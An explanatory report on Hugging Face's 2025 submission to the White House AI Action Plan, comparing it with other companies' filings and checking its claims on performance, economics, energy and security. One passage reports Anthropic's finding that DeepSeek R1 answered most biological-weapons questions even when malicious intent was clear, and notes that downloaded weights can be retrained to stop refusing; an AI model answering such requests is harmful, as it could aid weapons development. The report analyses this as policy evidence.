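# Hugging Face's 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan

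## What the White House asked and what Hugging Face answered

The Trump administration invited the public to comment on what its national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, the AI Action Plan, should contain. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, sent the White House its proposals in March 2025. It recommended that the United States build its lead in AI on models and research that anyone can reuse, on systems that run with less computing power, and on the security practices of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025.

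### The request for information

President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave Trump's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit a plan to achieve this. The same advisers had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that hindered the new policy.

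The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then issued a request for information, a public call for comments that a US agency makes before it writes a policy. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opened the comment period on February 6. Agencies don't have to follow the advice they receive through such a request, and officials promised only to consider the comments. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages. Officials suggested about twenty topics, including chips, export controls, intellectual property, open source development and energy efficiency. The last two became central to Hugging Face's reply. Officials also encouraged concrete proposals and said they aimed to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

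Comments closed on March 15, and OSTP published them on April 24. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, hosts 10,068 of them on the official page, *Comments Received in Response to*. Staff had first removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* gives the comment period as seven weeks, but by the dates in the notice it was a little over five.

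### Hugging Face and its interest in the outcome

Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*, 2026). Developers share models and datasets publicly on its website, where other people download them, modify them and often upload the results. The company also writes free software, notably the Transformers and Diffusers libraries for loading and running models. In the submission, Hugging Face (2025) counted 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models. By September 2026, Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, put the figures at 18 million users and 3 million models.

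Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed the submission for Hugging Face. They sent it on March 14, a day before the deadline, and five days later the company published a summary, *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). The two texts differ in wording and sometimes in emphasis, but VentureBeat took most of its quotations from the summary and attributed them to the submission.

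Hugging Face gains from policies that favour open models because it hosts them and sells subscriptions to organisations that use its platform. Public money for open models would bring it more material to host and more potential customers, while limits on publishing models would reduce what it can host. Many of the examples in the submission are its own products, including the two software libraries, a guide to training models and several small models.

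The size of that interest became clearer in September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, Estrada (2026) put Hugging Face's annualized revenue at roughly $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. She concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for the company's place at the centre of open AI. Nvidia listed government restrictions on open-source models as a risk to the platform, according to *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's securities filing.

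Nvidia had already held a stake in Hugging Face since 2023 when the company wrote to the White House. As owner, Nvidia would have its own interest, because developers optimize most open models for its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that users will not need Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department is nevertheless asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key route by which AI models reach users, according to a Reuters report that Stan summarized in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The sale was still pending as of December 4, 2026, with a target of closing in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

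### Degrees of openness

A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on text. What other people can do with the model depends on how much of this work the developer publishes.

A closed model stays on computers that its owner controls. Users reach it through a product such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. They cannot examine the model, and their data goes to someone else's servers. The owner can also change the model or withdraw it.

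The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, train it further on its own documents, and keep using the same version for years. In a report on the state of open models, Hugging Face (2026) pointed out that a government can adapt an open-weight model to local data under its own laws and run it on domestic hardware. But neither the hospital nor the government can tell from the weights alone what text the model was trained on.

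A fully open model comes with its training data, code and training procedure as well as its weights. Outsiders can search the data for errors or planted material and check whether test questions leaked into it. With enough computing power, they can also repeat the training. The submission's main example is OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2.

Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman call fully open models "maximally open", but only when discussing security. Elsewhere they mostly write "open" or "open-source" for both fully open models and less open ones. Such loose usage is common in the field. A speaker in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, who studies how developers use the word, guessed that the people in the room would give a dozen different meanings of "open AI". The ambiguity matters for policy because a programme that supports "open" models could fund either kind,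 and only a fully open model lets outsiders study how the developer made it.

### First pillar: open ecosystems

Hugging Face divides its submission into three "pillars" with six, six and four recommendations. Although OSTP had encouraged concrete actions, none of the sixteen comes with a budget, a draft law or a deadline. In most of them, Hugging Face asks the government to support, expand or encourage something, often an existing programme.

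Hugging Face begins its argument for the first pillar with how modern AI came about. Companies that sell closed models rely on PyTorch, a free software library for building models, and on published research into the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hugging Face argues that technical progress comes from many institutions, and that shared infrastructure and data let their contributions add up. It cites estimates of large economic returns from open-source software and test results in which small open models matched or beat closed ones. It adds that businesses choose open models to avoid the cost of training their own, to adapt them to their work, and to avoid depending on a single supplier.

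Two of the recommendations concern computing power. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme, begun as a pilot, that gives researchers computing power, data and tools. Hugging Face takes part in it and wants the government to implement it fully and expand it. The company also proposes that the government set aside part of all publicly funded computing for open-source AI projects, which would help small companies as well as research teams.

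The third recommendation, on data, is the most detailed of the sixteen and is based on the rising cost of training data. Developers used to train models largely on text they could collect for free, but Hugging Face says the supply of such text is shrinking. Publishers now sign licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the developers of closed models. As a result, according to Hugging Face, good data now costs nearly as much as the computing needed to train a leading model, or more. A large company can afford both, but a university group or a startup might get computing time through a programme like NAIRR and still be unable to buy the text, so cheaper computing alone would not help it much.

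Hugging Face does not mention a further difficulty that affects fully open models in particular. Their developers have to release the training data, and a publisher that sells access to its archive has little reason to let a buyer give the archive away. Even a rich developer might therefore be unable to use licensed text in a fully open model.

As a remedy, the authors want the government to increase the supply of data that everyone can use. They propose tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data repositories, and simpler compliance rules for responsible data sharing. Two sub-points fill this in:

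- The government should invest in open, high-quality datasets. The authors' models are a catalogue of trusted data from the AI Alliance, an industry group, and a project to digitize public collections at the Boston Public Library.
- It should set clear rules for anonymizing data, managing consent and tracking use. For fields such as healthcare and climate science, it should support data trusts, bodies that hold data on other people's behalf and control who may use it.

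These measures would give small developers more free material but would not change the price of licensed material. Hugging Face does not ask the government to limit the licensing deals or change copyright law.

The other three recommendations in this pillar concern who shapes AI and how it is evaluated. First, Hugging Face wants programmes that help hospitals, manufacturers and schools develop systems for their own needs, so that they do not depend entirely on general-purpose products from the largest companies. Second, it wants NIST, the US standards agency, to play a bigger role in bringing together experts from universities, industry and government. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, which Hugging Face says shaped its own tools for documenting and testing models. Third, it asks for better public data for evaluation,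 because developers who test a model on poor data learn little about how reliable it is.

### Second pillar: efficient and reliable adoption

The second pillar deals with organisations that want to use AI but cannot afford much of it. Hugging Face names two obstacles, cost and energy, and emphasises inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. Developers train a model once or a few times, but users may send it millions of requests a day, so inference can consume more energy than training over the model's life. Cheaper inference would help every user, including those who never train a model.

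The submission names three techniques for this, quantization, pruning and distillation, without explaining them.

**Quantization** stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, the 7 billion parameters of OlympicCoder, a Hugging Face model for writing code, occupy 112 billion bits, or about 14 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits each, they occupy 3.5 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, although running the model takes some additional memory. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round each parameter to one of them, and the rounding errors can make the model's answers worse.

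**Pruning** removes parameters that contribute little to a model's answers. An engineer might delete single connections or whole layers, then briefly train the remaining network to recover lost performance.

**Distillation** trains a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs, which often contain more information than ordinary training text. For instance, the large model can supply a probability for every possible next word, while a sentence from a book supplies only the word its author chose. The small model is cheaper to run but usually cannot match the large one on everything. The technique has become contentious because a developer can also apply it to a competitor's model. Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter defending distillation as a long-established research method that people should not confuse with theft.

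Two of these techniques, quantization and pruning, link the second pillar to the first because they require access to a model's weights. Outsiders can therefore apply them only to open-weight and fully open models. Many do so, and Hugging Face's 2026 report describes individuals and small groups who compress and adapt large companies' models and then redistribute them.

Hugging Face bases three recommendations on its argument about cost. First, it asks for funding for research on models that perform well with less computing and energy, including ways to transfer a large model's abilities to a much smaller one and models that run on edge devices, such as phones or sensors. Second, it asks for federal standards for measuring and reporting how efficient AI systems are. It compares these to Energy Star, the government-backed label for appliances that use little electricity, and expects buyers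 to choose efficient products when they can see the difference. Third, it asks the government to promote using the most efficient tool that meets the performance requirement. For example, an agency that only needs to sort incoming documents by subject could use a model with a few hundred million parameters instead of a general-purpose chatbot many times larger.

The rule works only if the agency can tell whether the small model is good enough, and the remaining three recommendations address that. Agencies should share AI expertise so that each doesn't have to learn the same lessons alone. Organisations that buy AI systems, including government agencies, should get the training and technical means to test them. The government should also invest in evaluations that reflect the variety of real uses and users. Hugging Face objects that developers now run many evaluations privately, and that others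 can't compare the results or examine them closely.

Hugging Face also argues that locally hosted open models are more reliable "by design". A closed model's behaviour can change when its owner updates it, while a model on an organisation's own machines stays the same until the organisation replaces it. The conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because a model that never changes will also keep making the same mistakes. But the stability does assure a hospital or a bank that it is running the same system it tested.

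### Third pillar: security and standards

Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman treat AI systems as "first and foremost digital information systems". They accept that AI brings some new problems, especially of scale, but believe decades of work on software security already provide most of what a government needs to start.

Hugging Face's main example is the software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, an organisation can check the list to see whether its software is affected. Hugging Face proposes that model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits, could serve the same purpose for AI when combined with information about the model's training. If researchers found planted material in a widely used dataset, an agency could then look up which of its models were trained on that dataset.

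The authors also think that the right degree of openness depends on what an organisation needs to protect. The company's blog post puts this most directly, with "different levels of openness needed for different security requirements", while the full submission works through the cases:

- In critical settings, where a system may need a security certificate, they favour fully open models. An inspector who has only the weights can test how a model behaves. With the training data and procedure, the inspector can also look into why.
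- For the most sensitive data, open weights may be enough. An agency can run the model in an air-gapped environment, meaning on computers with no connection to outside networks, so that nothing its staff type can leak to a supplier. The authors specify that the weights should come in a secure file format, since some older formats can carry hidden code that runs when a user opens the file.
- An organisation that wants control over the whole process can train its own model in a controlled environment. It then depends less on anyone else's finished model than on open tools and published methods for training.

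In all these cases, security means protecting the organisation that runs the model. Hugging Face does not discuss what an attacker might do with the same weights after downloading them.

Hugging Face also argues that open tools have diplomatic value, because software that others can freely adopt tends to shape international practice. It cites the influence of open testing tools from the UK AI Security Institute and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, and expects American investment in open-source software to give the United States more influence when governments and companies negotiate global standards.

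The pillar ends with four recommendations. The government should build its own capacity to develop AI systems for specific purposes, which it could use where a general-purpose commercial product might put information at risk. It should work with companies on evaluation, combining agencies' real use cases with industry's technical skill, and prioritise test data and tools that everyone can use. For this work, the authors would build on the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that NIST had brought together. The government should also extend established cybersecurity practice to the software and data transfers on which AI depends.

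The last of the four, on documentation, could affect the makers of closed models most. Hugging Face wants everyone who uses AI where security is at stake to know enough about how a system was developed to spot risks before deploying it. Companies that sell closed models would have to disclose information they now keep private, which developers of fully open models already publish. Hugging Face doesn't specify whether this would be a legal duty, a condition for selling to the government or a voluntary standard.

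## How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others answered

The largest American AI developers answered the request within days of Hugging Face. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, filed on March 6. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, filed on March 13, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated the same day. Meta, which publishes the open-weight Llama models, gave its filing to the technology newsletter Platformer, whose *America crafts an AI action plan* includes several of Meta's arguments.

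Most of these companies wrote at length about China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cited DeepSeek in support of different policies. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta had been lobbying for theirs before DeepSeek was widely known. Google mentioned China only in a passage on patents.

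### Open models and the contest with China

Meta devoted most of its filing to defending the free publication of model weights. It expected developers worldwide to build on whichever capable models they could download. If American rules kept Llama from them, they would turn to DeepSeek, and a Chinese company would set the technical standard and decide which values the models carried. Meta therefore opposed export controls on open models. It also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible because it considered them more secure and easier to adapt, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

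Hugging Face makes a similar request of the government but argues from shared research and lower costs. Meta's argument is better suited to officials who worry about China, but it is also open to a stronger objection, because researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Platformer noted this, and Meta left it out. Whether the objection justifies controls depends on how American and Chinese open models compare. Withholding Llama would barely hinder a Chinese laboratory if DeepSeek's models were just as good. If American models were well ahead, controls would deny something useful to the laboratory, but also to every other foreign developer.

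OpenAI, which made its money from closed models, called open versus closed "a false choice". It wanted both kinds to spread so that other countries would build on American technology, and it asked that developers in friendly countries have ready access to open models. It considered DeepSeek's R1 at best on a par with several American models, but it worried about how narrow the American lead had become.

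OpenAI also compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure. Its two main reasons were that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. The concern about data applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or API, but not to a bank that runs the weights on its own machines. Manipulation is a harder problem because the bank can't rule it out by testing the weights, and DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data for outsiders to search.

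The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, made the submission closest to Hugging Face's and filed it on the same day (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that open-source AI helps the American economy, and asked the government to prefer open models for its own use and to formalise NAIRR, the federal computing programme for researchers. Like Meta, it opposed export controls on open models. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, also argued for public access to weights, but PYMNTS reported that it wanted antitrust enforcement against dominant companies too, which Hugging Face did not request.

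Google did not discuss open-weight models, although it publishes a family of them called Gemma. Its calls for openness concerned data standards and programming interfaces that would let government agencies switch between cloud suppliers.

### Anthropic's test of DeepSeek R1

Anthropic gave the most direct reason to worry about open weights. When it asked R1 about biological weapons, the model answered most of the questions, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. But Anthropic also said that R1 did "not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities", meaning that it lacked the knowledge to be dangerous.

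The test therefore measured refusals, and it doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with R1. Anthropic did not report how many questions it asked or how other models responded to them. The concern is about later models that answer such questions as readily as R1 but with greater knowledge. Anthropic had some evidence that models were gaining this knowledge, because its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. A developer can watch for such requests and block them if its model is closed, but not once someone has downloaded the weights. That person can also train the model to stop refusing.

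Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic, but did not call for a ban on open models. It asked the government to keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, and to have NIST work with the intelligence agencies on security evaluations. If those evaluations produced evidence of critical risks, Anthropic said, developers should be required to test their systems.

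Anthropic considered the matter urgent because it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, which its summary of the filing narrowed to late 2026 or early 2027. It defined the term as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person would, works on its own for days or weeks, and can control laboratory and factory equipment.

OpenAI and Google also wanted the government to test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they wanted participation to be voluntary. Google proposed "home government" testing, under which other countries would accept an American evaluation instead of running their own.

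Hugging Face preferred open test data and tools, which suit a hospital comparing two systems for reading scans. They work less well for biological weapons tests, because the questions could help someone build a weapon and a developer could train a model to pass them. Anthropic asked for classified computing facilities for security tests like these. A government could run both open and classified tests, but Hugging Face did not say which tests it would allow to be secret.

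### Export controls on chips and weights

Export controls restrict sending certain goods or technology abroad. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, an export control that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy.

Google thought the AI diffusion rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's country tiers but move most countries into the top one, leaving in the middle only those that had let export-controlled chips reach China. It also suggested banning Chinese-made equipment, and models that create security risks, in top-tier countries.

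Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Countries in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a review, which Anthropic considered an opening for smugglers. It also asked the government to control the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. That matters because developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which much of the computing goes into generating many attempts at a problem, and training then reinforces the successful ones.

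Anthropic also called for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It did not say which weights, and the four measures it listed next all concern chips, smuggling or enforcement. For Hugging Face, this was probably the most important omission in any of the filings. A company with a closed model can comply with an export control by securing its computers and refusing some customers. But weights on a public website are available in every country, so a control that covered open models would in practice forbid publishing them. The diffusion rule had avoided this by covering only the weights of the most powerful closed models.

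Anthropic also warned in its filing that the theft of even one leading model could seriously damage the whole system of chip controls, because a model's weights contain the results of computing that the thief's country could not have bought. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would give that country the same results for free. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion, but someone could use it to argue for tighter restrictions, so supporters of open weights need a reply. Meta's reply was that China would have capable models anyway.

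OpenAI took a middle position, arguing that any controls on weights should balance protecting American intellectual property against getting American models used instead of Chinese ones. The companies' positions also matched their interests. Controls on open weights would have barely affected OpenAI and Anthropic but hampered some of their competitors, while Meta and Hugging Face depended on the freedom to publish.

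### State laws, liability and disclosure

OpenAI's first request was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. A company selling one model nationwide would have to comply with every bill that passed, and states would find these laws easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would voluntarily share information about their models' risks and abilities with a single federal office. In return, they would receive intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. As an example of such a rule, OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

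The exchange favours the companies, which would escape binding laws in return for cooperation they could stop at any time. OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that withdrew or whose model did badly in a test, but it acknowledged that only Congress could override the states. Google also asked for state laws on the most advanced models to be overridden, but did not propose the exchange. Uber and JPMorgan Chase also wanted preemption, PYMNTS reported, and Meta warned that differing state rules would raise its costs.

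Google also asked for protection from liability. It argued that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and that a model's developer often can't see what customers do with it, so developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer objected that Google would escape responsibility even if someone used a future model to create a new pathogen. Google's principle doesn't fully support exempting developers, because they control which requests a model refuses and whether to release it. The principle would help developers who publish on Hugging Face, who know even less than Google about how people use their models, but Hugging Face never raised liability.

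Anthropic and Google partly agreed with Hugging Face's proposal on documentation. Anthropic wanted companies to move towards a common standard for disclosing how they develop, test and protect their models. Google supported model cards and was willing to give business customers some information about training, but it opposed any mandatory disclosure that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's safeguards. Google may not be willing to give as much detail as Hugging Face wanted for security-sensitive uses.

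### Copyright and the price of data

OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to train models on copyrighted work without buying licences. They relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from a text and do not reproduce it for the public, so training leaves the work's commercial value intact. It added that Chinese developers would use the same material regardless of American law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google stressed that negotiating with large numbers of owners would be slow and unpredictable. Meta wanted the president to declare training fair use by executive order, although courts decide such cases and an order could not have settled the lawsuits over it.

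More than 400 people from Hollywood, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission arguing that AI companies should negotiate licences as other industries do. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that paying for data would immediately hand victory to China. The licensing deals that Hugging Face described support that criticism, because they show that the richest developers can buy what they need, at least from large publishers.

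A broad fair use rule would help smaller developers more than the tax incentives and public datasets that Hugging Face proposed. OpenAI made a similar point about Europe, where copyright owners can opt out of having their work used for training, and said the resulting uncertainty hurts newer companies with small budgets most. But the rule would help fully open models less than open-weight ones, because fully open models come with their training data, and a right to train on a text does not necessarily include a right to republish it. Developers of open-weight models can keep that data private. Hugging Face's public datasets would help fully open models, so its omission of copyright matters less for them.

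### Energy and computing power

Hugging Face cited a projection that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, about as much as Japan, and concluded that the United States should develop models that need less. Anthropic instead proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027, when it expected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts. Running continuously, the added capacity would supply about 440 terawatt-hours a year, close to half the world total Hugging Face cited. Google and OpenAI also wanted more generation, more transmission lines and faster permits.

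OpenAI argued that efficiency would not be enough. It claimed that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the resources again, and steady progress requires rapidly growing amounts of power. OpenAI also said that the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. If each request takes a tenth of the energy but people make twenty times as many, total consumption doubles.

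This argument seriously weakens the case that efficient models will reduce national electricity demand. It is less of a problem for Hugging Face's main point, that efficient models would make AI affordable for a small company or a school. Improving efficiency is also compatible with expanding the power supply, and Google described large efficiency improvements while requesting more power.

The companies' positions were closer on computing for researchers. Google wanted scientists to have easier access to computing, datasets and advanced models. OpenAI suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". Neither adopted Hugging Face's idea of reserving part of publicly funded computing for open-source projects. Anthropic asked for government computing only for the government's own tests.

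### The positions side by side

The table compares the five companies. Meta's column follows the accounts by Platformer and PYMNTS.

| Issue | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | Fund and prioritise | Support alongside closed models | Test powerful ones for security risks | Not discussed | Use across government |
| Controls on weights | Not discussed | Balanced, if any | Yes, for "certain" weights | Not discussed | None on open models |
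| State AI laws | Not discussed | Preempt for participating companies | Not discussed | Preempt for the most advanced models | Warns of differing rules |
| Copyright | Not discussed | Training is fair use | Not discussed | Fair use and similar exceptions | Fair use by executive order |
| Public computing | Expand NAIRR, reserve a share for open source | Companies supply universities | For government testing only | Easier access for researchers | No position reported |
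| Energy | Smaller, more efficient models | Build more supply | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | Build more supply | No position reported |
| Testing | Open evaluations | Voluntary federal tests | Federal tests, mandatory if risks emerge | Voluntary tests that other countries accept | No position reported |

Hugging Face took no position on model weights, state laws or copyright, the issues on which the other companies sought legal changes. It mostly asked for money, data and expertise. Officials deciding whether to restrict weights therefore had the views of Meta and the AI Alliance, but not those of the platform where developers publish most of them.

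Hugging Face also did not mention China, DeepSeek or the deliberate misuse of models. Leaving out DeepSeek is odd, because the company said its OlympicCoder model came out of its Open R1 project, which set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 with public code and data. Hugging Face could have used R1 as its best evidence that open models were catching up, but that would have meant discussing a Chinese model that, according to Anthropic, answered questions about biological weapons.

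### The wider response

In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to map all the comments that OSTP published. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign each comment a primary and a secondary outlook from six options: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The model also discarded 485 comments for lack of policy content. The researchers then read 45 submissions closely, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI Alliance, but not Hugging Face's.

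They found that industry mostly wanted light regulation but was far from united, including on support for open AI. Older suppliers of business technology tended to present themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the leading AI laboratories and internet platforms tended to favour faster AI development. Anthropic was a notable exception and argued for safety. Universities and advocacy groups put more weight on trust, civil liberties and copyright.

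The labels are less reliable than the close reading. Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo before choosing Gemini, largely for its lower price. The two models' labels almost always matched on what kind of organisation had written a comment, but only about 85% of the time on its outlook, and matching labels could still be wrong. Carvão and colleagues also instructed the model to treat an emphasis on American leadership in international competition as the mark of a national security hawk. Meta defended open models with that emphasis, so its label could reflect its rhetoric more than its request. Hugging Face, which asked for much the same support for open models without mentioning China, would more easily have counted as an open AI innovator.

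The totals show how the respondents divided, but they are a poor guide to what the public thought. Everyone who commented chose to do so, and people with strong views or a commercial interest had the most reason to write. The researchers nevertheless describe the comments as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

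## Whether the evidence supports Hugging Face's claims

Hugging Face based its recommendations on four factual claims: that open models have caught up with closed ones, that open source returns about 2,000 times the money put into it, that efficient models would ease a shortage of electricity, and that openness makes AI more secure. It gave figures for the first three, but the original sources support narrower claims. It gave no figures for security, and later evidence on that claim is mixed.

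### Performance

Hugging Face cited two models as evidence that open research can match commercial laboratories. It wrote that Ai2's fully open OLMo 2 matched OpenAI's o1-mini and that its own OlympicCoder beat the latest version of Anthropic's Claude.

The claim about OLMo 2 appears to be a mistake. Ai2 released the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, the day before Hugging Face filed. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), this version outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. Ai2 did not mention o1-mini, which Hugging Face may have confused with GPT-4o mini because the names are similar. GPT-4o mini was a cheap model for everyday requests, while o1-mini was a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1 and did much better on hard mathematics and programming.

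Hugging Face repeated the o1-mini comparison in its March 19 summary. Its *Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* instead said that OLMo 2 rivalled "similarly sized" GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 models. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders could not check that comparison.

Even the comparison Ai2 did make needs caution. Ai2 took the OpenAI models' scores from an earlier report and warned that formatting problems had sharply lowered some models' results, including GPT-4o mini's on a reading test called DROP. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo 2, considered it comparable to the original GPT-4, released two years earlier, not the current version. Ai2's efficiency result was more impressive. OLMo 2 performed about as well as Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size,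 at a third of the training cost.

Hugging Face wrote in one passage that OlympicCoder beat Claude on "complex math questions" and in another, correctly, that it beat Claude on coding. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tested more than 40 models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. Each model wrote 50 solutions for each subtask of a problem. The contest allows only 50 submissions per problem, so the developers used a fixed rule to choose which solutions to submit. A solution earned points only if it passed every test for its subtask within a time limit.

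The developers had good reason to want such a demanding test. They had earlier taken seven solutions by DeepSeek's R1 that passed all the public tests for problems on the contest website Codeforces, and submitted them to the site, which runs longer tests. All seven failed.

The smaller OlympicCoder, with 7 billion parameters, scored 129 out of a possible 600 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93, according to *Does Hugging Face's 7B Model Beat Claude 3.7?* (V, 2025). No model reached the bronze medal threshold, which required a score in the top half of the human contestants. The larger OlympicCoder, with 32 billion parameters, also beat o1-mini, so Hugging Face could have made its o1-mini claim accurately about its own model.

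However, OlympicCoder is a specialized model that Hugging Face built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on nearly 100,000 programming solutions written by R1. When the developers asked it for the capital of Switzerland, it answered without its usual long reasoning, like the Qwen model it was built on. Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to draft contracts or summarize medical papers, which the olympiad did not test. The result supports the submission's claim that open models can surpass closed ones "in specific domains", but not its broader claim that open models "have caught up".

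Hugging Face also argued that models with 2 billion parameters could now do what had required more than 100 billion two years earlier, and saw this as "an accelerating path to parity". The trend shows that smaller models can reach a fixed level of ability. But developers of closed models can use the same improvements to build better large models, so the gap between the best open and closed models could stay the same or even grow while small models improve quickly.

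When OLMo 2 32B came out, Lambert put that gap at about 18 months, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs*. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Lambert was discussing a fully open model, and open-weight models are usually stronger, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate how much open models have gained. A lag of some months makes little difference to an office that sorts documents, but it matters to a researcher who needs the most capable system available.

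The best open-weight models are now Chinese. In November 2025 the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models in the United States and about as many in China. But many of the American laboratories released smaller models under more restrictive licences, and so had much less influence. OlympicCoder already depended on two Chinese models, Qwen and R1, in March 2025. Chinese developers have since provided much of the best evidence for Hugging Face's view that open models can compete, but their success weakens the suggestion that openness by itself favours the United States.

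### The 2,000-fold return

Hugging Face wrote that open systems have an estimated "2000x multiplier effect", so that $4 billion invested in them could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies that use them. The figures come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The paper estimates that writing the most widely used open-source programs once would cost $4.15 billion. If no open-source software existed and every company had to write its own version of each program it used, the estimated total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

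As Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, explains, the economists got the larger figure by multiplying the cost of writing each program by the number of companies that use it. The ratio between the two totals is therefore an average number of users per program, in which expensive programs count for more. Suppose there are only two programs:

| Program | Cost to write once | Companies using it | Cost if each company writes its own |
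|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000,000 |
| B | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $4,000,000 |

The second total is 2,000 times the first, but this ratio doesn't measure what another $1,000 would achieve. If a government spent that $1,000 on a third program that ten companies adopted, the same method would give a value of $10,000, or ten times the investment. Companies choose the most useful programs first, so the average return on programs that are already popular is likely to be much higher than the return on a new one.

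The method also assumes that companies would rebuild everything themselves. If they could buy a $50 substitute for A or B, free software would save each company $50, not $1,000. The 4,000 purchases in the example would then cost $200,000, and the ratio would fall from 2,000 to 100.

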